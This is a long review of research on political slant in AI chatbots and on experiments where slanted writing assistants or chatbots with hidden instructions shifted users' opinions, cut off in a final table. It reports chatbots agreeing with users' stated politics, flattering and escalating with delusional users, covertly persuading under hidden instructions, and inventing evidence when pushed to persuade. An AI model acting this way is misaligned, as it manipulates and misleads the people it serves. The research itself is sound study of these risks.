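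OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, almost 1% of the political responses could show signs of bias without the overall rate reaching 0.01%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) says that ChatGPT receives billions of prompts a day, and 0.01% of one billion is 100,000. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the 2025 test but gives no newer score.

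In November 2025, Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness. Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. One might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. A model scored well if it answered both requests with similar depth, effort and evidence. The researchers also counted how often answers acknowledged the opposing view.

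| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The comparison favoured Claude in one respect, because both Claude models ran with a system prompt to which Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. GPT-5's 89% is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users would get.

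Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge. When Anthropic had GPT-5 judge a sample too, the two disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A judge that looks mainly at tone will miss the unequal treatment when users on opposite sides of an issue each request an essay and one gets only a polite paragraph about the issue's complexity.

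Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

### How one model can look both balanced and one-sided

Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, but more than half of its answers did not acknowledge the other side. If one user asks it for an essay in favour of rent control, another asks for one against it, and both get equally strong essays without caveats, the pair is even-handed but each user has read only one side. Neither essay is flawed, because both users got what they asked for.

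The test contains equal numbers of requests from each side, but real users may ask for one side more often. If 80% of users asked for an essay in favour of rent control, 80% of Claude's essays on the subject would support it, and its even-handedness score would still be perfect.

A questionnaire could give a third result. If Claude could answer only "agree" or "disagree" on rent control, it would have to take a side, even if its essays were fair. A model that usually chose the left-wing answer would score as left-wing on the Political Compass.

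Grok's results also depended on the measure. It scored 96% in Anthropic's test. A few months earlier, the *New York Times* had found that changes to Grok's system prompt moved more than half of its answers to the right. The prompt may have changed again between the two tests, but a chatbot can also give right-wing answers to direct questions while writing good essays for both sides.

Of these kinds of evidence, free answers to ordinary questions best show what users are likely to read. Forced-choice tests mostly reveal tendencies that users seldom see, and paired tests measure fairness between users but not what any one user is told.

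### A preference for existing policies

Wynes, Shah and Milardović, at the University of Waterloo, found that chatbots tend to favour whatever policy is already in force, a slant that is neither left nor right. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asks whether wind farms should have to stop their turbines during bird migration, which would give up 1% of the emissions savings. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the prompt presented the pause as an existing rule and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

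The researchers wrote 24 dilemmas of this kind, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each plan once as new and once as existing. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers. They advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and about 34% of the time for new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the six largely share this tendency.

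The researchers also put the difference as a ratio of odds, and found the odds of a go-ahead to be 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two averages alone give a lower figure:

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) = 4.5

The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the dilemmas. The effect is large by either figure, but its cause is less certain. In the turbine example, a chatbot that tended to answer "no" would have given the same advice both times. The researchers also found no clear signs of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

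A chatbot that cautiously favors existing policy helps whichever party wrote the current law. It could seem left-wing about healthcare in a country with a public health service and right-wing in a country without one. A researcher who tested it in only one country might mistake its caution for ideology.

### Answers that follow the user's wording

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a model's slant depends on the person asking, whereas the tests described so far treat slant as a property of the model. Its test, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten models and ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and uses questions from national election surveys as a neutral baseline.

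The researchers reworded some questions by swapping only politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". They reworded others to include an assumption, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. In a separate test, they left the survey question unchanged and added a short biography of the user.

They scored the position in each answer on a five-point scale. Swapping the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and swapping the assumptions moved it by 1.14. The gap between answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models were reacting much more to stated politics than to demographic stereotypes. Lazovich had already found in 2023 that ChatGPT-3.5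 tended to give left-leaning users more positive statements about left-leaning public figures.

Changing the terms in a question moved the seven open models to the other side of an issue in 16.9% of paired questions, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Most of the reversals among the closed models came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. In free text, the three closed models switched in only 1.2% of pairs on average, so Luna's rate must have been below 4%. A researcher who used only multiple choice would conclude that Luna's political positions were unstable, but users reading its free-text answers would rarely see it change sides because of a single loaded term.

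Some of the shift may come from the models' general tendency to agree. In the multiple-choice version of the assumptions test, the models rated separate statements from each side, so a model that agreed with everything would seem to follow the user's politics. For eight of the ten models, however, the assumptions had a larger effect in free text, where there were no statements to agree with. But a free-text answer to a question about strained hospitals will naturally discuss the strain, and a judge may score that as taking a side.

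Wording that favoured the generally liberal side moved the models' answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23. OpenAI likewise found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. A lack of room on the scale cannot explain the difference, because models already near the liberal end would have had less room to move that way. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that a model may respond more readily to cues that match its existing lean, but their test could not confirm this.

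### An audit of 160 people's own accounts

POLI-SHIFT used invented biographies, while CITP tested whether ChatGPT's answers change with what it has learned about real people. Its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races, and ran the audit from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections.

Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions. The researchers did not share any of this with ChatGPT, although it may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations. A browser extension then submitted the same set of questions to ChatGPT through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

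The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. In one, the user cares most about the cost of living and asks whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide personal details. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

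ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the researchers measured this baseline variation by comparing the two answers each person got with memory off. Personalised and unpersonalised answers differed by 0.12 SD more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Personalised answers also moved an average of 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party.

These standard deviations measure how much the slant of the answers varied, not how far anyone's opinions moved. The shift is also too small for anyone to notice from their own conversations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a personalised answer would favour the user's party more than an unpersonalised one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

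The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to the questions about voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised.

A chatbot may change its emphasis to suit a user's interests rather than to flatter them. If someone has often asked ChatGPT about union contracts, it might begin with each candidate's record on labour, which could make the Democrat look better to that user. Remembering what people care about is part of an assistant's job. The published results don't separate this kind of relevance from an attempt to please, and in both cases the user gets an account of the race slightly closer to their own side's.

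CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The evidence that memory changes the slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it moves answers towards the user's party (p < 0.05). The participants came from only five states and were all willing to install a researcher's extension. But the audit may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off.

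### Why tests through the programming interface can miss this

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. This is cheap and fast enough for tests with thousands of questions. But the model has no memory of past chats unless the researcher supplies one, so a Democrat and a Republican who sent the same question this way would get the same answer, apart from random variation.

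The app can differ from the API in other ways, because companies add system prompts, filters and tools. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. Researchers therefore can't correct API results for this difference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

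The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. A political audit could go out of date just as fast, with no announcement that the model had changed.

Kirgis and colleagues did not test political slant, had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and used temporary chats, which exclude memory. Wang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and nine benchmarks, including tests of social bias and flattery. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app, and adding system prompts collected by outsiders did not reliably close the gap. Wang and colleagues also turned memory off, so personalisation from past chats can't explain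 the gap, but they could not be sure that the app and the API were running exactly the same model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. These studies give good reason to doubt that API results describe what users see, but they don't show in which direction API measurements of political slant are wrong.

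### Where an unintended slant comes from

A model may lean left because of the text it learned from. Some groups write far more of the web than others, so it is not a balanced sample of public opinion. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the strong lean in English could come from pretraining data or from post-training, but developers disclose too little about either for outsiders to tell.

Evidence from Santurkar and colleagues (2023) points to post-training as a source of chatbots' left-leaning slant. They compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans. Base models leaned conservative, while models trained on human ratings leaned left. If web text were the whole explanation, the base models should have leaned left as well. But those models are now several generations old, and developers have since changed both their data and their methods.

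People who rate a model's answers could unintentionally cause such a shift by preferring answers that match their own values. Safety training might have a similar effect, because a model that has learned never to demean immigrants or gay people may also become more sympathetic to the policies that advocates for those groups support. This is plausible, but none of the studies described here isolates the effect.

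Ratings can also train a model to agree with the user, since people tend to like answers that match their views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency, which fits Huang and Cai's finding that post-training largely determines when a model gives in to the user. They say researchers would have to compare versions saved at successive stages of training to find the cause in a current model.

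A measured slant therefore doesn't prove that anyone imposed it. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 to avoid taking partisan sides, so any remaining lean probably exists despite the company's efforts. One trait the company rewards is not pushing people to "challenge their perspectives", which could make Claude more willing to go along with a partisan user. Showing that a company or government imposed a slant requires other evidence, such as the instruction itself or a comparison like the one between Grok and its business version.

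### Pushing everyone one way, or agreeing with each user

A chatbot can lean the same way for everyone and also adjust to each user. Let L be the lean that all users get, on the scale where negative numbers favour Democrats, and let a be the shift towards the user's own party. Then:

slant of the answer to a Democrat = L − a

slant of the answer to a Republican = L + a

With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the average is L, whatever the size of a. Averaging the answers from all accounts would therefore not reveal personalisation, so the Princeton team needed to know each participant's party. The team found a shift of 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points on its scale. This table combines that shift, and a larger one, with invented values for the common lean.

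| Common lean (L) | Shift towards the user (a) | A Democrat gets | A Republican gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

In the second row, both users get answers that favour Democrats, but the Republican's answers favour them less strongly. In the third, the chatbot agrees with its users so readily that the Republican gets answers favouring Republicans, although the chatbot leans towards Democrats on average.

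This makes an agreeable chatbot a poor tool for shifting a whole country's opinion in one direction. It would give the strongest version of the message to people who already believe it and the weakest to those who don't. To win over opponents, a propagandist would have to train the model to stop agreeing with them, or add an instruction strong enough to override that tendency.

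## Experiments on people who use a slanted model

The tests described so far measured only the models' answers. To learn whether slanted answers change people's opinions, researchers randomly assign some people to a slanted model and others to a neutral model or none, then compare the groups' opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from what each group was assigned. But if the comparison group had no chatbot, the difference could come from the information in the answers or the conversation itself, rather than the slant.

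People would usually encounter an imposed viewpoint while a chatbot was helping them with some other task. The most realistic experiments therefore slant the help people get with their writing, and the least realistic instruct a chatbot to win an argument.

### Slanted help with writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

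With only one instruction, the model's suggestions shifted to the writer's side when the writer argued firmly against the intended view, much as chatbots adapt to their users' politics. The researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it was slanted toward in their posts. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly shifted most. But on average, people with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post shifted noticeably.

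Their stated opinions shifted less than half as much as their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, while the posts shifted by about 0.5 SD.

Some of the same researchers tested the idea again on a larger scale in two preregistered experiments, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. In Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes both designs.

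In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions from an AI, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then rated their position on the tests from 1 to 5. Questions on unrelated subjects disguised the purpose of the experiment.

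People given slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those who wrote unaided. If answers on that scale have an SD between 1 and 1.5 points, the difference would be roughly 0.3 to 0.45 SD, larger than the effect in 2023. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the task. They then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and the control group did not. The result therefore cannot be explained by the groups having held different opinions to begin with.

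About 30% of users accepted none of the suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because users chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less of its text, so this group probably included many people who disagreed with the assistant. That should have made a shift towards its viewpoint harder to find.

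Few users noticed the slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, people were less likely to notice an imbalance when the assistant agreed with them (10%) than when it disagreed (30%).

### Chatbots with a political lean

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave people a chatbot to consult instead of a writing assistant. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each participant to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's politics and its position on each subject.

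Participants first gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, then asked the chatbot about them and gave their opinions again. One subject was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, which conservatives tend to support. Another was the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law that liberals tend to support. About 81% of participants began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine.

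The chatbots shifted the views of people in both parties. On the conservative subjects, the odds that a Democrat shifted further towards the conservative side were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. On the liberal subjects, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also made people more favourable. An accurate description of a law against wildlife trafficking probably makes most readers like it. The measured effect of a slanted chatbot therefore depends on what the neutral one tells people.

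In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot a plan, discussed it and submitted a final one. Democrats with the conservative chatbot moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved about 8% the other way. Both figures are changes from participants' own first plans, but in 12 of 16 comparisons the change also differed significantly from the neutral group's.

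The budget task invited people to take advice, and nearly half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion. Their decisions also had no consequences for them. The task is good evidence that a slanted adviser can change a decision people don't feel strongly about, but weaker evidence that it can change their beliefs.

### Chatbots that nobody told to take sides

Fisher and colleagues created the slant they tested, but *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested unmodified models, with instructions to discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive candidates for president. Of 935 registered American voters, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts about the candidates.

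All three models tended to favour Biden in these conversations. Voters divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversations. Among those who talked to a chatbot, the average for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the writing group, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

Potter and colleagues also reported that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which looks much larger than the change in the average. The lead depends only on which side of 50 each person is on, so a voter who moves from 50 to 51 adds as much to it as one who moves from 50 to 100. About 24% of the initially neutral voters moved to Biden's side, which raised his lead a lot but barely changed the average.

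A stronger slant was not always more persuasive. Llama 3 favoured Biden most and had the largest effect on neutral voters, but it moved Trump supporters least, from 6.8 to 7.6 points for Biden. GPT-4 favoured Biden least and moved Trump supporters from 8.2 to 11.5 points. Some Trump supporters reacted against the chatbot, including one who complained about "the crap the AI spouted". Someone trying to win over opponents might therefore do better with a slant those opponents don't recognise.

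The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show that the model's slant caused the shift. Voters may have learned something they liked about Biden's policies, or enjoyed the conversation.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question with better comparisons and found no effect. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned each person to have no conversation or to discuss the proposal for three minutes with an unmodified model, a model told to argue one side, or a model told to present both sides. People then chose "support" or "oppose".

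For the unmodified group, the researchers picked the models that had leaned furthest left or right on each subject in earlier tests. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A balanced conversation made no detectable difference either. The researchers stopped recruiting when the chance of finding an effect became too small, as they had agreed in advance.

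These results conflict less than they seem to, because the unmodified chatbots may have shown people little slant. The researchers had measured each model's lean by having it play a voter and answer "support" or "oppose", which often reveals tendencies users never see. When they asked newer models real political questions, LLM judges rated between 64% and 80% of the answers as neutral.

The measurements also differ in sensitivity. A 100-point scale can register a two-point shift in someone who still prefers the same candidate, but a choice between "support" and "oppose" can't. When the odds are converted in the same way as the paper's other results, the upper end of the interval is a shift of about 1.4 percentage points. That rules out a large effect from ordinary chatbots, but not a smaller one that could matter in a close election.

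### Chatbots told to persuade

When Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same models a short instruction to argue one side, conversations with the instructed models moved people 10.6 percentage points more than conversations with the unmodified models did. Participants saw an ordinary chat box and didn't know about the instruction. Of these experiments, this one is closest to what an operator could do by editing a system prompt.

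Aldahoul and colleagues found that people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. Fisher and colleagues had found that such people changed their views readily, but the difference may be due to the topics used. Few Republicans know of a party line on the Lacey Act, while most know of one on gun control. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that the model would be equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a person's party, and they say the result needs to be replicated.

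Averaged over all the slanted and unmodified conversations, the effect was 3.5 points. The researchers note that this is larger than the effect of typical campaign advertisements, which have moved votes by about 1 to 2 points. But the average combines groups that showed a large effect with groups that showed roughly none, so it would have been different if more or fewer people had been assigned to the models with instructions. Opinions on a policy are also easier to change than votes.

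The following table compares the experiments described so far. In all of them, researchers measured the effect soon after the task or conversation.

| Experiment | People | What they used | Compared with | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | Slanted autocomplete | Writing unaided | About 0.2 SD |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 | Slanted autocomplete | Writing unaided | Nearly half a point out of 5 |
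| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | Chatbot with a set lean | Own first plan | About 8% of a budget, for opponents |
| Potter and colleagues | 935 | Unmodified chatbot | Writing alone | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100 |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,523 | Unmodified chatbot | Balanced chat or none | None detected |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Same people | Chatbot told to argue a side | Unmodified chatbot | 10.6 percentage points |

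The largest experiments try to make chatbots as persuasive as possible, so their results are best read as an upper bound. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would turn a shift of 6 points into one of about 9. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person had smaller effects.

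The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but this doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model pushed to supply more evidence may run out of good evidence and invent some, and the amount of evidence may be what persuades people.

Researchers now cite a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, as evidence that chatbots can change people's voting intentions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had to type, so they could not use their voices.

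### How the slant might work

Writing an argument may change the writer's mind, even if a machine suggested the argument. Williams-Ceci gave PsyPost three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer what they think from what they wrote, or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily.

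The weaker effect of the static list supports a role for writing, because those people read the AI's arguments and then wrote without its help. But the list came before the task, while the suggestions appeared as people decided what to say next, so the suggestions may have worked better because of their timing. The people who accepted no suggestions are also a problem for the theory, unless reading the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words.

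In their preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues attributed biased writing assistants' influence on users' attitudes partly to people including biased views in their own writing. In the published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they make only the more cautious claim that easier access to biased information does not fully explain the influence.

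For chatbots that argue, the number of factual claims seems to matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains from training and instructions to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the person, and conversations that encouraged people to think through the subject, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This fits the view that persuasion depends mostly on content. That view does not explain the effect of autocomplete well, because its suggestions were only a phrase or two long. Jakesch and colleagues also found that their assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence, whereas the effect should have grown as good arguments accumulated.

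People may also be less wary of a chatbot because it seems neutral. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and so resisted opposing views less. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, only 15% of people whose assistant's suggestions contradicted their views thought it lacked knowledge or expertise.

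An experiment with openly partisan chatbots is consistent with this. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Some combinations changed how warmly people felt about the parties, but their own positions on the issue did not measurably change. This may be for reasons other than the chatbot's openness about its party, since participants had picked issues they cared about and the researchers designed the conversations to challenge expectations about the parties, not to win people over.

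Aldahoul and colleagues asked people before the conversations whether they believed chatbots are neutral, and found no reliable difference in how easily those who did and those who didn't were persuaded. This suggests that trust in neutrality isn't the main cause, but the question may have been too crude, since someone can think chatbots are biased in general and still trust the answer on the screen.

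A slanted model may also influence users through what it leaves out. Someone acting as mayor who reads only about crime, for example, may spend more on police even if every sentence they read is true. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, GPT-4 sorted the chatbots' arguments by persuasion technique and by theme. The techniques did not differ significantly between the three versions, but the themes did. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equality and vulnerable residents.

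The experiments described here don't isolate the effect of leaving out facts, because the chatbots also took sides openly at times. Researchers could test this separately by giving some people a complete answer and others the same answer with a few important facts removed. If opinions differed afterwards, the omission would have to be the cause.

### Why one warning failed and another worked

Telling people about a slant is the easiest defence. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before the task and told others afterwards. The senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

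In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) got the opposite result with a different warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried in three exchanges to persuade each person of the economists' view.

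People were randomly assigned what to read about ChatGPT's politics before the conversation. The general warning mentioned that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The partisan warnings told Republicans that the training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. A stronger version added a note about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

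| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General | About the same | None detected |
| Partisan, light | 0.93 | 23% |
| Partisan, strong | 0.86 | 28% |

The last column shows how much smaller the fall was with a warning, as a percentage of the fall without one: (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely gave up the belief was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with one.

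The real percentage reduction in persuasion may have been larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed a belief, and some of them would probably have expressed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points in every group, ChatGPT's own effect would be 1.00 without a warning and 0.66 with the strong one, a 34% reduction. The experiment had no group without a conversation to measure this change.

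The content of the warnings best explains the conflict with the autocomplete result. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning failed in the same conversations in which the partisan ones worked, so a difference between tasks can't explain that contrast. Science News likens the autocomplete warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People can't tell from such a notice which claims to doubt, whereas a warning that the chatbot is on the other side indicates which way its claims may lean and gives people a reason to defend themselves.

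The kind of task may also contribute. People who had read the strong partisan warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, but users can't argue with autocomplete. Its suggestions appear in the middle of the user's own sentence, and users have already read a suggestion by the time they reject it.

Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that talking to a slanted chatbot doesn't by itself make people resist its influence. About 54% of those who talked to one recognised that it was biased, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much it influenced them and the others. This is weak evidence, because it compares only about 100 people who noticed the bias with a similar number who did not, and the two groups were not randomly assigned. People may also notice a bias without believing that the chatbot opposes their party.

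The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. If warnings had removed 28% of a shift of 0.45 points, the reduction would have been about 0.13 points. If the 1,097 people were in four equal groups and their changes in opinion had an SD of 1 point, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.09. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least two standard errors, so they would usually miss a real reduction of 0.13. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the warnings made no "dent", which suggests an estimate near zero, but with groups of that size, that doesn't exclude a small effect.

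One experiment could settle most of this by giving partisan and general warnings to people using autocomplete and to people using a chatbot. If the partisan warning worked in both tasks, its content would explain the difference, but if it worked only with the chatbot, the task would explain it.

Even the strong warning left more than 70% of the measured shift intact. It also reduced the influence of a chatbot that was giving accurate information, so readers kept more of their mistaken beliefs. The researchers made the same chatbot seem left-wing to Republicans by telling them about Altman's donations to Democrats, and right-wing to Democrats by telling them about a gift to Trump's inaugural fund. Both facts were true, so the warnings themselves relied on selective emphasis. A politician could use the same method against a fair chatbot that contradicts him.

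### From a paid task to ordinary use

All of these experiments create the exposure they study. Jakesch and colleagues paid people $1.50 to write at least five sentences on a subject they had not chosen. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages to the chatbot. Some people were not interested even when paid. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, participants waited out the timer without typing anything in 391 of the conversations.

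Outside an experiment, people can ignore politics altogether, so the share of users who change their minds also depends on how many ever discuss a policy with a chatbot. These experiments don't measure that number. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) similarly notes that experiments have long found larger effects than appear in the real world.

The slants were also stronger than those that researchers have measured in most commercial chatbots. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. They also picked a subject on which few people have fixed views, and Fisher and colleagues picked subjects that many people had never heard of. These choices suit a first test, because an effect that didn't appear under such conditions would probably not appear anywhere, but the results don't justify predictions about elections.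 Naaman told Science News that changing an election result takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania", but his experiments measured opinions on policies, not votes.

The choice of comparison group can also make an effect look larger. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people watched a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds, while others could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. The extra time alone could explain an advantage for the chatbot.

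There is little evidence on how long the shifts last. When Kim and colleagues contacted their participants again after at least a month, 82% responded, and nearly all of the effects on feelings and perceptions had disappeared. But Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. That chatbot was used to persuade people and gave them specific evidence to remember, whereas a slanted autocomplete suggestion gives no such evidence.

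Repeated use could also have effects that a single session can't. A slanted assistant might influence a daily user slightly each time, before the effect of the last session has worn off. Or the user might learn to recognise the slant and discount it, as regular readers of a partisan newspaper can. Experiments that last a few minutes cannot show which is more common.

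## A field experiment on hidden persuasion in everyday use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment by the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. They tested the effect of a hidden slant in AI conversations over eight weeks. Participants mostly chose what to talk about. The researchers wanted to know whether a company could quietly impose a viewpoint through its AI, as had happened clumsily with Grok's replies about South Africa.

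### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a choice between two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences, so that the new chatbot had this information from the start.

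For four weeks, the researchers paid people small sums to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
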